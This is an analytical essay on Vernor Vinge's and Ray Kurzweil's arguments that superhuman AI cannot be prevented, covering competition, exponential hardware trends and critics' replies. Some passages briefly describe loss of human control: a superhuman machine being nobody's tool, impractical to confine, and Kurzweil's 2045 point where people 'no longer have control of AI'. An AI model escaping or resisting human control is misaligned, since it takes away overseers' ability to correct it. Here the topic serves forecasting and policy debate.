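# Vinge and Kurzweil on whether superhuman AI can be prevented

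## Vinge's 1993 argument that competition makes superhuman intelligence unstoppable

Superhuman AI means a machine that outperforms people at intellectual work in general. The inevitability claim is that if such a machine is possible, someone will build it, whatever people decide. Its best-known early advocate was Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. Vinge made the case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion in 2001 and 2005, but he argued from an exponential trend in technology that he thinks no institution can change.

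Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which the models people use to predict the future stop working. The word had appeared in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, about technology that accelerates until it approaches "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essential part, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb. Around 1998, in replies to commentators whom the economist Robin Hanson had brought together, he explained that he meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it, not that anything becomes infinite.

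The mechanism in Vinge's argument came from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Vinge was less optimistic, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

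### Possibility, date and prevention

Readers of Vinge tend to conflate three claims: that superhuman intelligence is possible, that it will arrive by a certain date, and that nobody can prevent it. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. Good, for example, thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which refuted his date but not his reasoning about machines that design machines.

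The claim that superhuman AI cannot be prevented is unusually hard to test. If 2030 passes without it, a believer can answer that it was never possible or that it needs more time. If someone does build it, that will not prove that nobody could have stopped them. Evidence against the claim would be a case in which people held off building a powerful technology even though they could have built it and stood to gain from it.

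Vinge was confident that superhuman intelligence was possible because he saw several ways to reach it. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. Large networks and their users might "wake up" together as a superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, and biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Only the stand-alone computer is strictly superhuman AI, and Vinge did not think it was the easiest route. He expected more from combining people and machines, which he called intelligence amplification, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

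Vinge later gave this variety more weight. In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) described the breadth of projects as one of the strongest arguments that the Singularity is likely. He counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers, many of them unaware that they were part of the enterprise. Vinge did not spell out what this means for prevention, but a ban on AI research alone would leave people free to continue working on networks, prosthetics and brain interfaces.

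Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, based on decades of steady improvement in computer hardware. Three of his four routes to it depended directly on hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

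Experts disagreed widely about how far computer hardware lagged behind the brain. In August 1992 the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reported that most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's processing power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assume, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

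Moore's Law, the observation that the computing power of new chips doubles every 18 months to two years, can be used to estimate when these gaps would close. At that pace, a thousandfold gap closes in 15 to 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in roughly 50 to 66. With the larger gap, hardware would match the brain between about 2042 and 2058, well outside the window, even if the trend never faltered. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so that self-aware machines would appear only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

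### The argument from competition

None of this settles whether people could choose to stop. For that Vinge had a separate argument, which takes up a single short paragraph of the essay. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever has it.
2. The advantage is so compelling that a law or custom against the advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.
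3. Progress towards superhuman intelligence would therefore continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it.

Vinge put the conclusion in one line: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will."

Vinge's appeal to competition shows more directly that a ban by one country would fail than that a ban by every country would. If one country forbids a line of research and its rivals do not, the rivals get the results first, and the country gives up its lead without stopping the research. But Vinge also raises the case in which all governments fear the research and forbid it, which leaves no rival outside the ban. The argument then needs somebody to break the ban, perhaps a government that cheats or a laboratory that works in secret, and Vinge did not explain why somebody always would. His only example of such a law is the fictional prohibition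 on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

Vinge needed further premises to reach the stronger conclusion, but he left them unstated. One is that many actors can do the work. If only two or three could, a ban would need only their consent, and each could monitor the others. Vinge's later count of researchers gives this premise some support, though a field with many contributors may still have few organisations able to take the last step.

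Another argument is that nobody can enforce a ban. In notes for a talk at the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005, Vinge wrote that there are "very good arguments" that banning forms of research is futile, but he did not list them. He added that no ban can reach secret military research on intelligence amplification. Secrecy does make any ban harder to enforce, but how much harder depends on the work, since inspectors will find a project that needs a large, conspicuous facility more easily than one that a few people can run on ordinary computers.

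The argument also assumes that the winner keeps the gains, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view, elsewhere in the essay, that a machine far more intelligent than people would be nobody's tool. If he is right, whoever builds it first may not benefit, and a government in deadly fear would presumably see that and have less reason to race. Vinge also thought it impractical to confine a superhuman system, and expected competition to favour less restricted systems over safer ones.

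Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers responsible, who would believe they were only adjusting some parameters. If nobody can tell in advance which step will produce superhuman intelligence, competitors will keep taking steps that each look profitable, and an effective ban would have to forbid much ordinary, useful automation. Read this way, the argument doesn't require anyone to want superhuman AI. It does require people to remain ignorant of where the danger begins, so it would lose force if they learned to recognise when they were getting close. Whether rivals who see the danger must still race is a question for game theory, and the answer depends on what each expects to gain.

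### What Vinge left open

Vinge began his discussion of whether people can avoid the Singularity by conceding that it might not happen at all, and he cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had both argued against thinking machines. If the sceptics were right, or if neurons were as powerful as some at the workshop suspected, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the design work needed for further improvement. People might see the result as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. By 2010 Vinge judged that performance had not levelled off. The fastest computers had passed a million billion operations a second, and hardware still seemed to be following Moravec's projection.

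Vinge later decided that his 1993 essay had missed the best objection. *Technological Singularity* (2013), an anthology reprint of the essay, includes notes from 2003 in which he wrote that the hardware might arrive and people might still be unable to organise the parts into anything superhuman. He expressed this in a half-joking formula, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", S = k log H, where S is the greatest possible effectiveness of software and H is the effectiveness of the hardware. If H doubles at regular intervals, S rises by only a fixed amount each time, so exponential progress in hardware yields at most linear progress in software.

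Around 1998, Vinge said that he was not claiming the Counterpoint as a true principle and that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. He would bet on the Counterpoint if programming remained a deterministic branch of engineering, but he thought the Singularity was probably on its way if the builders of very powerful systems turned to non-deterministic methods borrowed from biology. Neural networks, which developers train instead of writing out line by line, have since become the standard way to build AI, so the Singularity now looks more likely by Vinge's test.

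Vinge also thought that people have some say in how superhuman intelligence arrives. In 1993 he wrote that humans are "the initiators" and are free to set initial conditions that make the outcome less hostile, although, as with an avalanche, it may not be clear where to push. In his 2003 notes, he wrote that a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes decades, would leave time to plan and experiment, while a "hard takeoff", which takes a few hundred hours, would leave almost none. The most nightmarish hard takeoff he could imagine was one that arises from an arms race between two states. The competition he expected to defeat bans could therefore also cause the outcome he most feared. In a September 2005 talk, he proposed encouraging public research on intelligence amplification, so that large numbers of people could keep up with events and offer counsel. He accepted that this might not slow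 the transition.

### Later statements

In his replies of around 1998, Vinge welcomed the description of the Singularity as one scenario among several. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had argued that it was both good and very nearly inevitable. Vinge admitted that he wanted to agree, but said that many successful ideologies, true or not, have paired a "Good Thing" with an "Inevitable Tide of Time". He added that the pairing is sometimes correct. The novelist David Brin had suggested that humanity might retreat into a more traditional society that discourages dangerous exploration. Vinge answered that such a world would have its ups and downs. His 1993 argument implies that competition would break such a society apart, but he did not raise that objection.

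Vinge also grew wary of forecasts based on trends. In notes for a talk at the USENIX computing conference in April 2005, he advised programmers not to accept any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and to work out a variety of credible scenarios instead. He offered four: a collapse of computing, hardware growth that levels off, the Singularity, and law enforcement by ubiquitous computers. The advice applies to his own forecast of 2005 to 2030, which he had based largely on a hardware trend, yet he still stood by it in 2010. That window now has four years left.

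Vinge gave his fullest account of the alternative in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a February 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He described an "Age of Failed Dreams" that begins when large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Buyers lose interest in faster hardware that nobody can exploit, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. Research that depends on better computers then stagnates too. He sketched three long-term futures beyond that age: a return to nuclear confrontation, a peaceful golden age, and a cycle of disasters and recoveries, which he found much more plausible than the golden age. People do not avoid the Singularity by deciding against it in any of the three.

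Vinge said in the same talk that he still regarded the Singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. The phrase ranks the Singularity above the other futures that civilisation survives, but it gives no probability and leaves open that catastrophe is more likely. In *Superhuman Imagination*, a May 2007 interview in the magazine Reason, he repeated that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He thought governments would find it very hard to block, except by blowing up the world, and were somewhat more likely to pervert it. Asked what might prevent it, he put physical disasters first, above all nuclear war between states. He put a failure to connect the parts second and a serious misjudgement of the brain's computing power last, and did not mention bans.

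Vinge gave a more guarded version of the argument in a March 2008 interview, which David Orban published after Vinge's death as *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024). He said that successfully suppressing a technology is "almost always impossible", and that suppression usually confines the technology to elites or the military and leaves the planning to self-appointed experts. This is close to the weaker conclusion, that a ban changes who holds a technology. By saying "almost", Vinge also allowed that some bans may succeed. Someone could accept all of these claims and still think that an agreement among every capable builder might hold.

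## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and why he thinks nothing will stop it

Vinge used hardware trends to predict when superhuman intelligence would arrive, and argued from competition that nobody can prevent it. Ray Kurzweil made the trend central to his case. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalled that he began modelling the growth of technology in the 1970s, while inventing machines that read printed text aloud, because he saw that most inventions fail through bad timing. The models grew into a general theory, which he used in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) to argue that computers will inevitably match the human brain and then vastly exceed it.

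Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean technological change so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. He thinks most forecasters miss it because they assume progress will continue at its present rate. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so the assumption seems to work for a few years and then fails badly.

### The law in three steps

The law of accelerating returns holds that evolutionary processes, technology included, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. Kurzweil builds it from two feedback loops and a claim about limits:

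1. The methods that one stage produces help to create the next. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, and do so more quickly, so the rate of progress grows exponentially.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it. The growth rate then grows exponentially too, which makes the growth double exponential.
3. Any single method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve: it starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a limit. A new paradigm then takes over, and the overall growth continues.

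Kurzweil applies the same law to biological evolution and treats technology as its continuation. The first steps of life took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* emerged within hundreds of thousands.

Exponential growth usually ends when a resource runs out, as it does for rabbits that reach a new habitat. Kurzweil argues that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are much harder to exhaust: the growing stock of tools it has already produced and the variety of its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computing but does not expect anyone to approach that limit this century.

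Without the third step, the law would imply that computing levels off when silicon chips do. In 2005 Kurzweil explained the step by saying that research interest and pressure increase whenever a paradigm nears its limit. That is a good reason to expect people to look for a successor, but they may not find one in time.

### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. They span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators and machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, or integrated circuits. Moore's Law describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

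Kurzweil's points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He also reported exponential growth in DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications and miniaturisation, and argued that the Singularity would come from all of these together.

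### The model and the fitted curve

Kurzweil also offered a small mathematical model of why this happens. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = C1·W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = C2·V. Putting the first equation into the second gives

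dW/dt = C1·C2·W

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W0·e^(C1·C2·t), where W0 is the knowledge people start with. V also grows exponentially, at the same rate, as in Moore's Law.

The result depends on the assumption that power rises in direct proportion to knowledge. Kurzweil calls this assumption conservative because separate innovations often multiply each other's effects. But if each addition to knowledge increased power by less than the last, for example if power rose only with the square root of knowledge, his equations would give growth far slower than exponential.

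To obtain the second exponential, Kurzweil adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially, as e^(bt). Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing in use, N·V:

dW/dt = C1·C2·N·W = C1·C2·e^(bt)·W

The growth rate of W is C1·C2·e^(bt), which itself grows exponentially. The solution, W = W0·exp[(C1·C2/b)·(e^(bt) − 1)], is a true double exponential.

Kurzweil printed a different solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), which he mistakenly called a double exponential. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so his formula equals Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), and its relative growth rate rises only linearly.

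The slip does not affect his forecasts, which come from a separate curve that he fitted to the historical machines. That curve is a double exponential:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6·3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
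| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The curve reaches that figure late in 2023, the year he predicted a $1,000 computer would match one human brain. It reaches 2 × 10^26, the capacity of ten billion brains, in 2049, the year he predicted a $1,000 computer would match the human race.

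Kurzweil's forecasts from 2000 onwards also assume hardware designed for neural-network calculations. He thought this hardware could do them at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary processors, which makes the forecast dates about six years earlier.

The second exponential matters more the further ahead Kurzweil looks. If price-performance had kept growing at the rate the curve gives for 2000, a $1,000 computer would match one human brain in about 2028 and all human brains in about 2068. Acceleration therefore brings the first date forward by four years and the second by eighteen.

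Acceleration also makes Kurzweil's dates less sensitive to mistakes about the brain. He calculated that if neurons were a thousand times more complex than he assumed, his dates would slip by about nine years, and if they were a billion times more complex, by about 24. At the steady pace of Moore's Law, closing a billionfold gap would take 45 to 60 years. So the doubt about neurons that Vinge took seriously in 1993 matters much less to Kurzweil's forecast, provided the acceleration continues.

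Kurzweil said that hardware as fast as the brain was necessary to make a computer intelligent, but not sufficient. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain in enough detail to copy its methods, and thought that microscopic robots travelling through the brain's capillaries could do the scanning by about 2030. The price-performance curve does not measure progress in scanning or software, and Kurzweil based these predictions instead on trends in scanning and miniaturisation, and on early models of single brain regions such as those that process sound.

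### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This depends on his premise that the rate at which people replace one fundamental technical approach with another doubles every decade.

The figure follows if the rate of progress doubles every decade and every year in a decade is counted at the rate reached at the decade's end. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80, and so on up to 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460. But the rate is lower until the decade ends. If it doubles smoothly, the total is (10/ln 2)·(2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years.

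Kurzweil seems to have counted in the first way, since he also says that a century of progress will take only 25 years. At their closing rates, the first two decades bring 60 years of progress and half of the third brings another 40, for a total of 100. Smooth doubling would take about 30 years to produce the same progress. The difference matters little to his argument, because even 14,800 years of progress in a century would transform the world beyond recognition.

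The doubling every decade is harder to check than the price of computing, because someone has to decide what counts as a fundamental change. In 2005 Kurzweil supported his claim of acceleration with fifteen lists of key events in biological and human history, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. In all of them, the gaps between events shrink towards the present. The lists support the idea that history speeds up, but they don't establish that progress can be measured and added up in years.

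### The economic imperative

Even a regular trend can depend on choices that people could make differently. Kurzweil thinks they won't, for economic reasons. He describes progress towards human-level machines as the result of "millions of small advances", each with its own commercial justification. As in Vinge's argument, the work can continue even if nobody wants superhuman AI.

Kurzweil's example is his speech-recognition company, Kurzweil Applied Intelligence. Each slightly more intelligent version of its software was worth more to customers, and sales rose. The previous version would sell for perhaps a quarter of the current one's price, and the company could not give away the version before that. The three main surviving competitors stayed close to one another in quality, while firms that fell behind, such as Speech Systems, went out of business. Between 1985 and 2000, the price of such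 software dropped from $5,000 to $50, and its vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000.

Kurzweil generalised from this to all intelligent technology. His argument rests on ordinary market competition, in which a company that declines to improve its product loses its customers. To stop the progression, he wrote, people would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition". He also called giving up technological advancement "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. Vinge made a similar point about the advantage of automation, but he had rival governments in mind as well as rival firms.

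The example shows why one company cannot stop alone. Like Vinge's argument about rival countries, it is less relevant to a rule that binds every competitor. Markets already operate under many such rules, and governments introduced them without repealing capitalism. Kurzweil also argues that broad bans would drive the work underground, leaving the expertise to the least responsible people. He does accept relinquishment, the deliberate giving up of a dangerous technology, when it is narrow enough. He developed this qualification in his exchange with the computer scientist Bill Joy.

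### Regulation as "stones in a stream"

Kurzweil answered the objection about government regulation in the ninth chapter of his 2005 book. He wrote that regulation has had no measurable effect on the trends he describes, which arose while extensive regulation was already in place. He expected the economic forces behind technology to keep growing stronger unless a "worldwide totalitarian state" emerged. He compared controversies over particular technologies to "stones in a stream", with progress flowing around them.

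Kurzweil's main example was embryonic stem cell research, for which the United States had restricted federal funding. He argued that the controversy accelerated work on other ways to develop the same therapies, such as turning skin cells directly into other types of cell. Embryonic research also advanced, with a major new centre at Harvard and a three-billion-dollar bond issue in California. He saw the same pattern in telecommunications, where internet telephony was bypassing many regulations, and in genetically modified crops, which Europe was beginning to approve despite strong opposition.

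These cases show that progress can get around a partial obstacle. The federal government withheld money for one method but did not forbid the research, and other funders could pay for it. Scientists also had other ways to reach the same goal. A ban on superhuman AI would forbid the goal itself, so it would still apply if developers switched methods, though switching might make violations harder to detect.

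The claim that regulation has had no measurable effect has a similar weakness. Kurzweil's trends mostly concern the price and capacity of information technology, and governments had rarely tried to slow them. The trends continued under rules made for other purposes, which is weak evidence of what would happen under rules meant to stop them.

Kurzweil concedes that prevention is possible in principle when he names a worldwide totalitarian state as the exception. He is then claiming that only an intolerable government could achieve it. That is a political judgement about how much control a ban would need, and the price-performance of computers is not evidence for or against it.

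### How the curve and the economics depend on each other

Kurzweil's curve and his economic argument depend on each other, so they are not independent reasons for the same conclusion. He says that a competitive marketplace drives technology forward and fuels the law of accelerating returns, and that the law in turn transforms the economy.

In Kurzweil's model, the second exponential exists only because spending, N, grows. If spending were constant, the model would give ordinary exponential growth. If spending shrank exponentially, as e^(−bt), knowledge would level off at W0·e^(C1·C2/b), and if spending fell to zero, progress would stop at once. The equations therefore cannot show that nobody will stop the growth, because they assume that people keep paying for it.

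Spending may matter even more than Kurzweil's equations suggest. If knowledge brings diminishing returns, the first feedback loop is too weak to produce exponential growth by itself, but exponentially growing budgets would still produce it. A steady historical trend could come from either the feedback loop or growing budgets. In 2005 Kurzweil noted that computing had grown from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with more than a trillion dollars in yearly revenue, so the budgets behind his curve had grown too. New paradigms also cost money, and the pressure he expects to produce them comes largely from people who want to keep selling better machines.

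The economic argument, in turn, depends on the curve. Customers paid for each new version of the speech software because it was clearly better than the last. If improvements became small or very expensive, companies would have less reason to fund the next round, and competition would push them towards something else. Competition can explain why firms keep improving their products, but it can't by itself explain why those improvements should add up to superhuman AI by a particular decade.

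### From 2029 to 2045

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain's capacity by 2010 and personal computers to do so by about 2020. Effective software models of human intelligence would follow in the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges conversing with it by text could not tell it from a person. He has since given the date for this as 2029.

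Kurzweil set the Singularity in 2045 because of the scale of computing he expected by then. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reasoned that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity produced each year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of the book. He rejected the early 2030s as a date because intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. He expected superhuman AI well before 2045, however. He argued that once a computer reaches the human level it will necessarily soar past it, because machines are faster, remember more and can copy skills to one another. On his timeline, the Singularity in Vinge's sense therefore falls closer to 2029 than to 2045.

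In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates but stated the law more narrowly. He now argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. His new chart, which begins in 1939, shows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means single exponential growth without the upward bend he had found so striking in 2001. The old curve implies a gain of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023.

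His argument about prevention has also moved closer to Vinge's. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on technological risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he had not signed. He found the criterion too vague and thought a pause would sacrifice benefits in medicine, education and energy. He also saw a "serious coordination problem", because those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or nations that did not. This claim is more modest than his earlier one that stopping would require the end of capitalism, and it leaves room for an agreement among all serious competitors.

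In September 2026 Kurzweil still stood by his forecasts of about 2029 and 2045, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* on itmania.hu. He is less certain that the outcome will be good. In the 2024 book he wrote that life will change profoundly for the better by 2045 if people meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, and that if they fail, "our very survival is in question". In his view, people's choices decide how the transition turns out but have little power over whether it happens.

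Kurzweil openly says that this involves a loss of control. In 2001 he wrote that accelerating progress would dispel the illusion that people have a hand "on the plug". More recently, in BBC Science Focus's *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he described 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI". This troubles him less than it troubled Vinge because he expects people to share in the machines' intelligence by merging with them, first through links between the brain and computers. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said AI "did not come from Mars", and he regards building it as another way for humans to expand who they are.

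## Whether the exponential trends hold and lead to superhuman AI

Kurzweil argues that computing keeps getting cheaper at an accelerating rate and that cheap computing then leads to superhuman AI. Critics challenged both claims, and enough time has passed to compare Kurzweil's answers with what happened.

### The price of computing

The oldest objection is that exponential growth runs into limits. Kurzweil replies that a new paradigm takes over when the old one reaches its limits, and the record up to the early 2000s supports him. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined six long series of data on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject steady exponential growth in all six, but could not reject growth with ever shorter doubling times. Kurzweil had found the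 same acceleration in his data on 49 machines. Nagy and colleagues thought this acceleration raised doubts about whether the trends could last.

More recent measurements are well below his curve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how much computing buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips between 2023 and 2025. Epoch counts operations on single bits, so dividing its figures by eight gives the number of calculations at 8-bit precision, which is enough for much neural-network work.

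| Calculations per second per $1,000 | Early 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's fitted curve | 1.1 × 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| Average AI chip purchase | 7 × 10^13 | 1.75 × 10^14 |
| Shortfall | about 150-fold | about 600-fold |

Correcting for inflation roughly halves the shortfall, since $1,000 in 2001 was worth nearly twice as much as in 2025. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, also charges a high margin. But even Google's TPU v6e, priced at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, delivers only about 4.5 × 10^14 calculations per second per $1,000. *Halfway to the Singularity* (Letters from Prometheus, 2025) found a shortfall of two orders of magnitude for 2023 in data from Kurzweil's own 2024 book.

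The gap is widening because the growth rate is lower than Kurzweil expected. His curve implies a doubling time of under eleven months by now, but Epoch AI measured 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. If that rate continues, $1,000 will buy what he estimates is one brain's worth of computing in about 2037 instead of 2023. He chose 2045 for the Singularity on the assumption that $1,000 would by then buy about 10^26 calculations per second, but at the measured rate it would buy less than 10^18.

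Kurzweil's answer about paradigms has held up better than his curve, though not in the way he expected. He thought three-dimensional circuits would replace flat chips by about 2019. Instead, engineers got further gains from integrated circuits by designing them to do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but performs roughly 200 times as well. Progress has been uneven. AI Impacts found that between 2011 and 2017 the cheapest computing was improving tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. Price-performance was also nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. The old trend has continued, but without the acceleration that led Kurzweil to set his later dates so early.

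The total amount of computing has grown much faster than its price has fallen. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months as of January 2026. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly purchases of AI chips rose sixteenfold, from about $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold.

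It's also unclear whether costs fall with time or with production. Moore's law describes cost as falling exponentially with time. Wright's law describes it as falling with cumulative production, as x^(−w), where x is the number of units made so far and w is a constant. If x grows exponentially, as e^(gt), cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is exponential in time, just as in Moore's law. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that the two laws predict costs almost equally well. If production is the cause, progress would slow whenever people bought fewer chips, and a long, smooth trend would not be evidence that progress is independent of people's decisions.

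### Chosen milestones and the bend in the curve

Other critics thought Kurzweil had chosen his evidence to fit. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had compiled milestones that Kurzweil used to argue that history speeds up. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis objected that growth in nature follows S-curves, which are very hard to tell from exponentials early on. A quantity x on a standard S-curve grows at the rate r·(1 − x/L), where r is its initial growth rate and L is its limit, so at a tenth of the limit it is still growing at 90% of the initial rate. The milestones therefore fit a process that will soon slow down about as well as one that will not.

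Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth levels off within each paradigm, but not that it does so for technology as a whole. The dates of past milestones cannot settle the disagreement, because it concerns whether people will find another paradigm.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, pointed out in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that an exponential curve has no special point at which it turns upwards. Where the bend appears depends on the scale of the chart, so people at any date can believe they are just before it. Kelly also cited the journalist Kevin Drum, who had extended one of Kurzweil's charts of milestones towards the present.

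In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential looks the same at every point, but argued that its effects differ. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Its later growth from 10 million to 80 million, also in three years, changed daily life. He called Drum's extension of the chart "utterly invalid" because the chart had a logarithmic time axis, and said that such charts show only that change has accelerated.

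This is a good answer about consequences, but anyone who gives it can no longer use the milestone charts as evidence for a date. A historian might list events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, because recent events seem more important. The gaps would shrink towards the present in a regular pattern, and a historian working in 1900 could have produced the same pattern ending in 1900.

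Kurzweil has also changed his date for when the exponential curve turns steep. In 2001 he wrote that the exponential trends behind productivity were "just beginning this explosive phase". In 2024 he wrote that the world had entered the "sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s. By his own account in 2006, neither date is mathematically special.

Whether the trends hold also depends on which technologies are counted. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was picking points to fit his curves. Kurzweil (2001) replied in *One Half of an Argument* that the trends become clearer as he adds more machines. That holds for computers, but it doesn't answer the complaint that he passes over technologies that stalled. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, published on the forum LessWrong, made that complaint, and its commenters gave examples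 including nuclear power, drug discovery, construction and transport. The speed record for crewed aircraft, for example, dates from 1976. Kurzweil argued that transport had stalled because better communications met much of the need for it.

These examples only slightly weaken a forecast about AI, which depends mainly on computing. They count more strongly against Kurzweil's forecasts about medicine and the microscopic robots he expected to scan the brain.

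Kurzweil's record suggests that he often gets the direction of change right but expects it too early. According to Letters from Prometheus, volunteers from LessWrong checked 172 predictions he had made in 1999 for 2009 and judged 42% true, 46% false and the rest too vague. Of 105 predictions for 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. But many of the predictions for 2009 that were still false in 2012 had come true by 2020.

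### The complexity brake

Kurzweil had always acknowledged that cheap hardware does not produce intelligence by itself, and he expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this part of the argument. They described a "complexity brake": the further scientists get in understanding a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need, and the more often they have to expand their theories. Progress in neuroscience, they argued, is therefore irregular and does not keep pace with progress in computer chips.

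According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves considered three ways to get the software. Scientists could understand the brain in detail, engineers could duplicate it, or AI researchers could build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none was likely to succeed by 2045. A scan would not be enough to duplicate a brain, because it shows how the parts connect but not how each one behaves. AI Impacts replied that the argument lacked measurements. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, one cannot infer that researchers will miss a particular date without some estimate of both the rate of progress and the work remaining.

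In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had not dealt with the arguments in the book. One of those arguments concerns the genome. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil had estimated that the human genome compresses to 30 to 100 million bytes. Since the brain's design must fit within that, he concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, which gets most of its detail from repetition, randomness and learning.

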